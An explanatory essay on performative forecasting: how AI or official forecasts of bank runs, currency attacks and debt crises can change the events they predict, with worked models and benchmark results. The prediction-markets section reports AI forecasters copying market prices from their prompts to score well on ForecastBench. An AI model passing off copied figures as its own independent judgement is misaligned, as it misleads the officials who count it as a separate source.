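# Self-fulfilling forecasts by AI systems that advise governments

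## How a forecast can change the event it forecasts

A forecast about people can change what they do, and so change the event it describes. Economists and sociologists have studied this effect for about a century, mostly in published forecasts of prices and elections. It matters more when the reader is a government, because a government can do far more about a worrying probability than a newspaper reader can. Governments have begun to use AI in their threat assessments and warnings.

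A government's response to a forecast can make the predicted event less likely or more likely. Suppose a finance ministry reads a forecast that a mid-sized bank has a 60% chance of suffering a run, a rush of withdrawals larger than the bank can pay, within the month. The minister summons the bank's directors and drafts a guarantee of its deposits. If the guarantee comes out in time and depositors believe it, they leave their money in the bank and no run happens. But if a journalist reports seeing the directors arrive at the ministry on a Sunday, depositors may conclude that officials know of a problem and queue to withdraw their money on Monday.

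### The reaction function

When a forecaster announces a probability p for an event, the reaction function f gives the event's true probability, f(p), after the audience has taken in p. The announcement can be a number printed in a newspaper or given to a single official. In the ministry's case, f combines the effects of the guarantee, the journalist and the depositors.

A self-fulfilling forecast, once announced, makes the predicted event more likely, and a self-defeating forecast makes it less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each. A video service that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it, which makes the road busier. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) revisits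 an older textbook case, in which an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. The growers believe the forecast and plant less, which prevents the glut.

A forecast's effect depends largely on how people respond to what they expect others to do. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and forecasts about them tend to fulfil themselves.

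Both definitions compare the actual outcome with what would have happened if no forecast had been made, which nobody observes. Harel regards that comparison as useless to a working scientist and proposes checking whether a theory's predictions came true before people believed the theory and whether they came true afterwards. This test suits wheat prices, which can be checked every season, but it helps much less with a coup or a war, where there may be only one forecast and one outcome.

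A self-consistent forecast is still correct after its audience has read it. If f(p) is the event's probability after a forecast of p is published, then f(p) = p, and p is called a fixed point of f. Self-consistency is different from self-fulfilment. If a bank faces a 30% risk of a run, and a published forecast of 10% calms its depositors until the risk is 10%, the forecast is self-consistent but has made the run less likely. Usage varies, however. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call every fixed point self-fulfilling. They also treat fixed points as the standard of honesty for a forecaster, because a reader who sees p learns little about the actual risk if f(p) can be far from p.

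### The bank-run curve

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate all this with a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The curve is made up, not based on data, but it has the features that matter. At p = 0.1, p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, one of the brackets equals zero, so the correction is zero and f(p) = p, which makes all three forecasts self-consistent. The correction makes the true probability lower than the announced one between 0.1 and 0.6, and higher between 0.6 and 0.9.

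| Announced probability of a run | Probability after readers react |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.946 |

If a newspaper prints a 70% chance of a bank run instead of 30%, the actual chance rises from about 25% to about 72%, even though the bank's finances are the same.

The three fixed points differ in what happens after a small error. Suppose a forecaster announces p, learns that the resulting probability was f(p), announces that value next, and repeats the process. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the error by the slope of the curve at that point. The fixed point is stable if the slope is between −1 and 1, because errors then shrink toward zero, and unstable if it is outside that range.

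The slope of the bank-run curve at any p is 1 − 1.5(3p² − 3.2p + 0.69), which is 0.4 at p = 0.1, 1.225 at p = 0.6 and 0.64 at p = 0.9. An error of one percentage point near 0.1 shrinks to 0.4 of a point in the next round, while the same error near 0.6 grows to more than 1.2 points. A forecaster who starts at 0.55 moves to 0.538, then 0.523, and eventually reaches 0.1. One who starts at 0.65 moves to 0.660, then 0.672, and eventually reaches 0.9. Forecasts that start below 0.6 therefore move toward 0.1, and those that start above it move toward 0.9. Someone who knew the whole curve could announce 60% and be right, but someone learning from experience would almost never settle there. Machine-learning researchers study loops of this kind under the name performative prediction.

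### The debate of 1928 to 1954

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, believed that this problem made economic forecasting impossible. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he held that any forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, necessarily making the forecast wrong. He thought the new statistical methods of the 1920s could not solve this problem, which he saw as a basic difference between forecasting nature and forecasting society. Twenty years later the sociologist Robert K. Merton drew attention to cases in which the reaction to a prediction makes it come true, and named this the self-fulfilling prophecy.

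*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) replied formally to Morgenstern, as did Herbert Simon's work on election forecasts the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which change nothing because nobody hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can change events and still come true. Their answer requires the predicted quantity to have upper and lower limits, and the reaction function, which relates the outcome to the published prediction, to be continuous (without jumps). Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a fixed point, which is a prediction that comes true after it is published.

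For a single probability, the proof needs only school calculus. The gap f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1, because f(p) is itself a probability and must lie between zero and one. If f is continuous, the gap must equal zero at some p, and there f(p) = p. On the bank-run curve, the gap is 0.081 at p = 0 and −0.054 at p = 1.

Nobody disputes the mathematics, but critics have challenged the assumptions. Harel reports that one critic suggested the theorem might apply to no cases at all. The most common objection is to the assumption of continuity. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so it cannot vary smoothly. People's responses can also jump, as when shoppers treat $39.99 and $40 as very different prices. The objection about vote shares is much weaker when the forecast is a probability, because a probability can take any value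 between zero and one even if vote shares cannot.

Jumps in behaviour are a more serious problem, and governments are prone to them. Suppose a ministry guarantees a bank's deposits only if the forecast risk of a run is at least 50%, and the guarantee cuts the actual risk from 70% to 10%. Any forecast below 50% then leads to a risk of 70%, and any forecast of 50% or more leads to a risk of 10%, so no forecast is self-consistent. One can exist if the forecaster is uncertain about the trigger, because Oesterheld and colleagues define f as the forecaster's own belief, averaged over whatever the forecaster does not know. If the trigger is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%, f falls steeply over that range instead of jumping, and a forecast of 47.5% is self-consistent. This forecast is of little help to the ministry, though, because the real risk is still either 70% or 10%.

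The forecaster must also know f, which Palacio-Vera stresses is demanding. The curve depends on how much people trust the forecast, so each level of trust has its own self-consistent value, and a correct public forecast may exist that no forecaster ever finds. Harel adds that some reactions cannot be predicted, even in principle, because they are inventions. For example, an engineer who hears that an asteroid will strike in 100 days may devise a new way to stop it.

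Later theoretical results differ on whether accurate public prediction is always possible. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, a recent machine learning paper, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data. Its standard of accuracy, outcome indistinguishability, roughly requires that a chosen set of statistical tests cannot distinguish the forecasts from reality.

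Even where the 1954 theorem holds in full, it guarantees at least one correct forecast, but there may be several. The bank-run curve has three, so a forecaster could announce 10%, 60% or 90% and be right each time. Accuracy alone therefore can't determine which forecast to announce, even though the difference between 10% and 90% is enormous for the depositors.

Oesterheld and colleagues cite Banach's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that f has exactly one fixed point, and so a single answer, if its slope, ignoring the sign, stays below some limit smaller than 1 everywhere. This means that any change in the forecast must change the event's probability by a smaller amount. The bank-run curve breaks this condition in the middle, where its slope reaches about 1.245. A continuous curve that only falls, such as one for a government that does steadily more as the warning gets worse, also has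 exactly one fixed point. A continuous curve can therefore have several fixed points only if, somewhere in its range, a higher forecast makes the event more likely.

### Grading a probability

Anyone who pays or trains a forecaster needs a way to grade probabilities. A simple one is the squared-error score, also called the Brier score. If the forecaster gives an event probability p, the penalty is (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who said 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

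Suppose the forecaster believes that the true probability is q. The expected penalty for announcing p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) measures the event's own uncertainty, which the forecaster's report doesn't affect. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected penalty. If q is 30%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for announcing 30% and 0.25 for announcing either 10% or 50%. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, and strictly proper if every dishonest report does worse. The logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, it is equivalent to the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text.

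The argument assumes that q does not depend on the report p. If q is instead f(p), the term q(1 − q) also changes with p, and the report with the best expected score is not necessarily honest.

### Governments as readers

Predictions vary greatly in how much they can change the events they predict. Van Basshuysen, in *Performative Power in Science*, relates this power to a prediction's reach, its acceptance and its relevance to people. A forecast that goes only to a cabinet has almost no reach in the ordinary sense, but it can still change events more than a forecast on a newspaper's front page, because of what the cabinet controls.

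A government can affect an outcome much more than an individual depositor, who can withdraw only their own money. It can guarantee every bank account in the country, close the banks, call up reservists or arrest the organisers of a protest before it starts. Harel's analysis covers this case because it allows the set of people whose reaction matters to shrink to a single agent. Such strong powers make the reaction function steep, and rules such as "act above 50%" make it jump at the threshold.

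A classified forecast can still change the event it forecasts, because the government reading it may be the most powerful actor in the situation. Grunberg and Modigliani's private prediction, by contrast, did not affect the outcome because no one acted on it. Secrecy also makes the reaction function harder to study, because outsiders see the outcome without knowing what the forecast was, or that there was one.

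Depositors, currency traders and foreign general staffs also watch governments closely. They cannot read the forecast, but they can see an emergency meeting or a troop movement and guess what officials have been told. They may infer a higher risk than the forecast gave, because a ministry that prepares quietly for a 20% risk can look from outside like one that expects the worst. For a government, then, f includes both what the state does and what everyone else does after seeing it.

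### How good AI forecasters are, and who uses them

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that makes it search for evidence, split the question into parts and settle on a probability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a highly rated human forecaster gave 5 to 10%.

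Two organisations compare such systems with the best human forecasters, and their 2026 results do not quite agree. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Its July report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction platforms, a system from the firm Cassi AI became the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The human side of the comparison is weaker because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from those.

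In the first months of 2026, the online forecasting platform Metaculus had humans and bots answer the same 99 questions, and hid the human answers from the bots. The combined forecast of ten bots scored 1.25 points per question below that of ten professional forecasters. The 95% interval ran from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead, so the result is consistent with no difference between the teams. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The best single bot trailed the professional team by 4.51 points, which may be the more useful figure for a ministry that intends to buy one system.

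The gap has narrowed again since then. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, puts the professionals' lead at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Only four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The best systems and the best people are now about level on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, what follows?", and that experts still rated them below top superforecasters on such questions in November.

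These records also don't test whether a system can account for the influence of its own forecasts. A typical Metaculus question asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and no bot's answer was likely to change that number. A good score on such questions is evidence that a system can predict events its forecasts don't affect, but little evidence that it can predict how a finance ministry, and the depositors watching that ministry, would react to each forecast the system might give.

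Evidence of government use is patchier. Forecasting has long been a core part of American intelligence analysts' work (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, 2026). *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) lists threat assessments and "indicators and warnings" among the intelligence products to which AI is now being applied in the United States. In December 2025 the Secretary of War launched GenAI.mil, a generative AI platform for the military, and directed all personnel to build it into their work immediately. In late October 2026 the American firm Redpoint Advisors launched Rift, a tool that estimates the risk of conflict and protest in a given country, according to Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026).

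The clearest public example of a state acting on AI output involves a false report about the present. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe how the report, which AI had helped produce, circulated in the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. The episode is evidence of how readily a government may act on such material, but it involved no forecast that could have influenced the event it predicted. Documented cases of a government acting on a probability from an AI forecaster are harder to find. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, since intelligence agencies use AI "almost entirely in secret", according to Privacy International's *Artificial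 Intelligence Agencies*.

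## Bank runs, currency attacks and government debt

### A bank run in numbers

A bank lends its depositors' money to borrowers who repay slowly, but lets the depositors withdraw at any time. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents the standard model of how this mismatch lets a healthy bank fail because people expect it to. In an invented example, 100 depositors have each put 1 unit into a bank, which has invested all 100. Each unit returns 1.2 if the bank holds it until next year, but only 0.8 if the bank sells it now. Each depositor can take 1 now or wait for a promised 1.1. Ten need cash immediately, and the other 90 can choose whether to wait.

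To pay w depositors today, the bank must sell w/0.8 = 1.25w units. The rest grow to 1.2(100 − 1.25w) = 120 − 1.5w. The 100 − w depositors who waited share this amount, up to the promised 1.1 each. Waiting therefore pays more than withdrawing if (120 − 1.5w)/(100 − w) is greater than 1, which means w is below 40. If w is exactly 40, the two choices pay the same.

| Depositors who withdraw now | Units the bank sells | Value left next year | Payment to each depositor who waits |
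|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 105 | 1.10 |
| 25 | 31.25 | 82.5 | 1.10 |
| 40 | 50 | 60 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 62.5 | 45 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 75 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If a forecaster announces that 10 people will withdraw, and everyone believes it, the 90 who can wait do so and the forecast is correct. If the forecaster announces 50, each of the 90 chooses 1 today over 0.9 next year and joins the queue. The bank sells everything for 80, pays the first 80 people and has nothing for the last 20. The forecast of 50 was too low, but it caused the failure of a bank that could have paid everyone in full.

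A forecast of 100 withdrawals would have been exactly right, so the bank has two stable self-consistent forecasts, 10 and 100. A forecast of 40 could also come true, but only if exactly 30 of the 90 undecided depositors happened to withdraw, so it is as unstable as the middle fixed point of the bank-run curve.

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) describes a similar bank at which 25 of 100 depositors need cash early. The others run if they expect more than 56.25% of depositors to withdraw. Since that is far above 25%, a small worry does not start a run, which needs a trigger that nearly everyone sees and believes others have seen. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. Even readers who know the story is wrong may withdraw, because they expect other readers to believe it. Diamond and Dybvig's list of possible triggers includes "a negative government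 forecast".

In *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025) find a similar pair of self-consistent forecasts in a game where a group avoids a disaster only if enough members pay to prevent it. If the players trust the forecaster, a prediction that nobody will pay comes true, and in some groups so does a prediction that just enough members will pay. The two forecasts are equally accurate, but the group avoids the disaster only under the second.

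### What a guarantee changes

A government can prevent the bad outcome by promising to cover any shortfall, so that everyone who waits receives 1.1 whatever the others do. Waiting then always pays more than withdrawing, so a forecast of 50 withdrawals gives nobody a reason to withdraw, and only the ten who need cash do so. Next year the bank has 105 and owes 99, so the guarantee costs the government nothing.

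This works only if depositors believe the promise. If they doubt it and all 100 arrive, the bank can raise only 80 and the government must find the other 20. Diamond and Dybvig argue that a state has an advantage over a private insurer because it can raise taxes after a run instead of holding reserves beforehand. They also prefer insurance fixed in law to rescues at an official's discretion, because doubts about whether a central bank will lend can start a run. They cite the Federal Reserve's reluctance to lend in the 1930s.

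Banks can also protect themselves by halting withdrawals after a set number. If the bank in the example stops after ten, the other 90 depositors know it will still have enough to pay them, so they have no reason to hurry. But this works well only if the bank knows how many people really need cash. If 15 do, five go without. Insurance avoids this problem but creates another, since depositors who cannot lose money have little reason to avoid a reckless bank. Diamond and Dybvig expected that governments would have to regulate the banks they insured.

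### Why small differences in information matter

Diamond and Dybvig's model has two possible outcomes and no way to predict which will occur. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) traced this to the unrealistic assumption that everyone has the same information and knows that everyone else has it.

In one model of currency attacks, a government holds its currency at a fixed exchange rate. Speculators can pay a fee to borrow the currency and sell it, and they profit if the government gives up the fixed rate and the currency falls far enough. If the economy is very weak, the government gives up the fixed rate whatever speculators do. If the economy is very strong, the currency would fall too little to cover the fee, so nobody attacks. Between these extremes, the currency is "ripe for attack", and whether it falls depends on whether speculators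 expect each other to sell.

Morris and Shin then gave each speculator a slightly different private estimate of the economy's strength. This change leaves only one outcome for each state of the economy. A speculator with a very low estimate sells regardless of what others do. One with a slightly higher estimate expects many others to have lower ones and sell, so sells too. The same reasoning works in reverse from speculators with very high estimates, who don't sell whatever others do. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single threshold, and the attack happens if and only if the economy is weaker than that.

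When speculators' estimates differ only very slightly, the threshold is easy to calculate. Suppose the exchange rate is fixed at 100 and speculators pay a fee of 5 to sell the currency. A speculator right at the threshold thinks the government is equally likely to give up the fixed rate or hold it. If the government gives up, the speculator gains 100 minus the currency's free-market value, but the fee is due either way. Selling breaks even at a free-market value of 90, where an even chance of gaining 10 matches the fee of 5, so speculators attack if the value is below 90. If the fee rises to 6, the threshold falls to 88, and the government can defend a weaker currency.

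The model also explains how people can attack a currency that they all know to be sound. Suppose that the government is certain to give up only if the economy's strength is below 20, and that estimates are wrong by at most 1 point. A speculator with an estimate above 21 knows that the government could hold out. The speculator needs an estimate above 23 to be sure that everyone else knows this, and above 25 to be sure that everyone knows that everyone knows it. Each further level requires 2 more points, so no estimate is high enough for every level. A minor event that raises doubts about what others believe can therefore start an attack. In Morris and Shin's account, several European currencies were vulnerable to attack for at least two years before the crisis of 1992, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its crisis in 1994. Press reports in 1994 blamed the Mexican crisis on rumours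 of political trouble in one province.

A single threshold makes the outcome predictable in principle, but publishing the forecast can undo this. In these models, there is only one possible outcome if people's private information is precise enough compared with the information they all share. A precise public forecast gives everyone the same number, and may bring back the two outcomes. Morris and Shin recommended prominent announcements to calm markets, and they thought that the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue of the peso worked more because it was so public than because of the sum. By the same logic, a prominent official warning would help speculators to attack together.

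### How much weight a public forecast gets

A later paper, *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002), examines people who want to act correctly but also want to act like everyone else, as investors often do. Each person sees a private signal and a public one. Because everyone sees the public signal, it helps predict what others will do, so people give it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

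The size of this effect depends on α, the precision of the public signal, β, the precision of a private one, and r, the weight that people give to matching others, from 0 to 1. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The public signal's share of a person's decision is

α / (α + (1 − r)β).

If private signals are four times as precise as the public one, people who care only about accuracy will give the public signal 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the weight in their decisions. If r, the weight they put on matching what others do, is 0.75, that share rises to 1/(1 + 4 × 0.25), or 50%. Private errors tend to cancel out across a population, but an error in the public signal pushes everyone in the same direction. Morris and Shin concluded that publishing more information could leave people worse off when they have good sources of their own.

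Many readers took this as a case for official silence. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model supports openness. Making the public signal more precise does harm only if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which never exceeds 1/8. For harm to occur, the public signal's error variance must therefore be more than eight times that of a private signal. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on analysis than any private investor.

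By Svensson's formula, a public signal is better than none only if α/β is above 2r − 1, a stricter condition than the one for improving an existing signal. In the example above, α/β is 0.25 and 2r − 1 is 0.5, so improving the public signal would help, but having no public signal would be better still. Svensson regarded that comparison as hypothetical, because some public information always exists. Morris, Shin and Tong, replying in *Social Value of Public Information*, called his comment an important contribution on how much the result matters in practice.

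Unlike the announcer in this model, a government can also act on what it knows. *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) adds policy action to the model, which makes the case against publishing considerably stronger because an authority that can use its information directly has less need to spread it.

Neither side's result settles whether a ministry should publish a bank-run forecast. Svensson's calculation measures how closely people's actions match a fact about the economy that the announcement cannot change. But announcing a forecast of a bank run affects whether people run, which is the very thing being predicted. An accurate forecast of a run can do great harm, and greater accuracy does not necessarily reduce that harm.

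### Government debt

Governments can suffer something like a bank run when they need to replace old loans with new ones. Lenders who fear a default demand higher interest, which makes default more likely. The economist Guillermo Calvo described this process in 1988. Diamond and Dybvig had already noted that any borrower with long-term assets and short-term debts faces a similar danger, because each lender may refuse to renew a loan if the others seem likely to refuse.

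Suppose, for example, that a government must borrow 100 billion this year. Next year it will have 130 billion available with probability 80%, and 105 billion with probability 20%. If it cannot repay in full, it pays nothing. Lenders can get no interest elsewhere, so they lend if they expect to get back 100 billion on average. If they believe the probability of default is p, they demand a promised repayment of 100/(1 − p) billion.

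| Forecast probability of default | Repayment lenders demand (billions) | Actual probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0% |
| 4% | 104.2 | 0% |
| 10% | 111.1 | 20% |
| 20% | 125 | 20% |
| 30% | 142.9 | 100% |

If lenders trust a forecast of a 0% chance of default, the government can repay even in a bad year. A forecast above about 4.8% pushes the debt beyond what the government could repay in a bad year. One above about 23.1% pushes it beyond what the government could repay in any year, and in practice lenders would then refuse to lend. The self-consistent forecasts, meaning those that prove accurate if lenders trust them, are 0%, 20% and 100%. The country's finances are the same in all three cases, but the interest bill is zero with the 0% forecast and 25 billion with the 20% forecast.

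A government cannot easily guarantee its own debt the way it guarantees bank deposits, because the lenders' doubts are about the government itself. It needs a lender with more money, such as a central bank that can create it. Countries in the euro area do not control such a bank. In late July 2012, investors demanded more than 7% a year to lend to Spain for ten years. On 26 July Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, said that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the bank offered to buy the short-term bonds of troubled member states without a fixed limit if they accepted conditions on their policies.

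The European Central Bank never bought any bonds under its Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT) programme, but announcing it still affected interest rates. Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2016), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements*, estimated that the announcements lowered two-year rates in Italy and Spain by about two percentage points and left those in Germany and France unchanged. The bank-run model predicts this effect for a credible guarantee, but the effect does not prove that the earlier fear was self-fulfilling. Investors would also have accepted lower rates if they expected the central bank to bear some of the losses from a default that was likely anyway.

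### Moving events or only revealing them

A gloomy forecast may cause the crisis that follows it, or the forecaster may simply have seen the crisis coming. Diamond and Dybvig contrast their account of bank runs with an older one by the economist Irving Fisher, in which depositors run because the bank's assets are no longer worth enough to pay them. A Cato Institute essay argues that the theory of self-fulfilling panic fits American banking history poorly and that the run of 1933 was a run on the dollar.

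The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 has elements of both. On 8 March the bank, which served technology companies in California, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and planned to raise about $2.25 billion in capital. The plan was partly a response to a warning from the rating agency Moody's that it might downgrade the bank's credit. The next day depositors withdrew $42 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw about $100 billion more on 10 March, but regulators closed it that morning. About 94% of its deposits were not covered by federal insurance. On 12 March the US government promised to protect all the bank's deposits.

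By the end of 2022, the bank's long-term bonds had lost about $15 billion in market value, nearly as much as its entire capital. The bank had disclosed those losses in its accounts, but most depositors stayed for months. Then they all saw the announcement of 8 March at the same time and knew that others had seen it too. The announcement almost certainly determined when the run happened, but it is much less clear whether the bank would have survived without it.

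Researchers can separate the two explanations if something changes a forecast without changing the outlook for the event itself. The International Monetary Fund lends to governments and forecasts their economies. Its forecasts for a country depend partly on which official leads the team, and some officials are habitually more optimistic than others. Beaudry and Willems (2022), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, used the assignment of these officials to countries as a natural experiment and found that overly optimistic growth forecasts led to economic contractions a few years later, apparently because governments and private borrowers took on too much debt. This is direct evidence that an official forecast can alter an economy, although these forecasts were self-defeating rather than self-fulfilling.

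Credit ratings, which are in effect forecasts of default, have allowed similar tests. Agencies rarely rate a company above its own government, so a government's downgrade can lower the rating of a company whose business has not changed. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) compared companies at this ceiling with similar companies below it. After a government's downgrade, the companies at the ceiling cut investment and borrowing more than the others did. The lower rating had raised their borrowing costs, so the forecast itself affected the companies.

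An earlier change in ratings mainly revealed information. In 1982 Moody's divided its broad grades into finer ones, on a single day and without any change in the companies it rated. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, found that when a company's finer grade was better than investors had expected, its bonds gained value, its shares lost value, and its total value did not change. Investors had learned something about how risk was divided between bondholders and shareholders.

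The American bank stress tests of 2009 also seem mostly to have revealed problems that already existed. Regulators estimated how 19 large banks would fare in a severe recession, and on 7 May they published the results for each bank. Ten needed a combined $75 billion or so in extra capital. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. The published shortfalls did not start runs. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, which gave depositors a reason to stay. Without that promise, disclosure could have had a very different effect.

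### Prediction markets as public signals

Prediction markets publish forecasts around the clock. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that such a price can also coordinate behaviour. For instance, many donors may privately doubt a candidate, but each hesitates to withdraw support alone. A publicly visible fall in the price gives them a reason to expect others to withdraw.

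After President Biden's debate with Donald Trump on 27 June 2024, the chance of Biden withdrawing implied by the price on the platform Polymarket rose from about 19% to about 50% by the next day. Nechepurenko claims that the market became part of what donors, journalists and party officials were reacting to, but not that it caused Biden's withdrawal in July. In this argument, a price should matter most if it is public, trusted and lasting, and if the people watching it need to act together. Professional insiders probably respond more than ordinary voters.

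Some price changes in 2024 persisted much longer than others. Trump's price on Polymarket jumped by 11 cents after the debate, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its starting point. It jumped by almost the same amount after the attempt to assassinate him on 13 July, and that rise lasted. Nechepurenko combines persistence, one-sided trading and the number of traders involved into a credibility score, which is much higher for the assassination attempt. The score is a weak guide so far because it covers only three events, some of its inputs are rough judgements, and one-sided trading can be a sign of manipulation as well as of agreement. Nechepurenko also has not measured how much any price changed an outcome, which the argument requires. The paper includes the worrying observation that the most prominent market of the 2024 election was the least accurate.

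An AI forecaster can provide a government with an independent check on such prices only if it does its own forecasting. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several models had taken a shortcut on the ForecastBench benchmark by relying on the current market forecasts included in some of its prompts. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

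In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 entrants on ForecastBench. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price they were given, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 on its index without the price, barely above the 50 earned by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 70.9 by repeating it unchanged. Among the leading entrants, the one that most resembled the market was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. Dominus warns that resemblance does not prove copying, since two good forecasters should often agree. The human superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

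Other evidence is mixed. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, describes a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions. The AI system matched the market, and wrote in its explanation of one forecast that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was slightly less accurate than market prices on 1,610 questions, but averaging its forecasts with those prices gave more accurate results than the prices alone. Copying the prices could not have produced this improvement, so the system was contributing some information of its own.

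When an AI system copies a market's forecast, a government can mistake one source for two. If a ministry's analysts put the risk of a bank run at 10% and a market puts it at 40%, a simple average is 25%. If an AI system repeats the market's 40% and the ministry counts it as a third opinion, the average rises to 30% without any new information. In a market with few traders, someone could also buy enough contracts to raise the price and influence the AI's advice. Prices can overreact even without manipulation. According to Good Judgment, after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, futures prices implied a much higher chance that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates, while Good Judgment's own forecasters hardly changed their estimates. The Federal Reserve raised rates again on 22 March.

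### How a secret forecast leaks

A ministry may try to avoid all this by keeping its forecast secret. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) describes a benefit of partial secrecy. In its model, a treasury sets the budget of an agency that tends to exaggerate its needs, especially when the economic outlook is good. If the treasury keeps a detailed forecast private and publishes a vaguer one, it gets more honest advice from the agency without making its own decision any less informed. But the treasury in the model acts last, after hearing the agency's advice, whereas depositors can still react after they see what a government does.

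How much people learn about a secret forecast from a government's action depends on how often the government takes the same action for other reasons. Suppose a ministry secretly forecasts a 40% chance of a bank run in one week out of ten and a 5% chance in the other nine. It holds an emergency meeting in 80% of the high-risk weeks and, for unrelated reasons, in 5% of the others. Over 1,000 weeks, it holds 80 meetings in high-risk weeks and 45 in low-risk ones. A depositor who knows these figures and sees a meeting should conclude there is a 64% chance that the forecast was 40%. The average forecast behind a meeting is about 27%, compared with 8.5% over all weeks. In 45 of the 125 meetings, depositors would therefore infer a risk of 27% when the ministry's forecast was only 5%.

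A ministry meeting on the evening news is also a public signal. Depositors know that other depositors have seen it, so they give it more weight than an equally accurate rumour. Traders in prediction markets watch ministries too. If they raise the price of a bank-run contract after a meeting, an AI system that relies on market prices may report a higher risk to the ministry, which can take the rise as confirmation of the first forecast.

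The British bank Northern Rock suffered a leak of this kind in 2007. On the evening of 13 September, the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The loan was meant to keep the bank open, but news of it led depositors to queue outside branches the next morning and withdraw about £1 billion that day. The queues ended only after the government guaranteed the deposits on 17 September.

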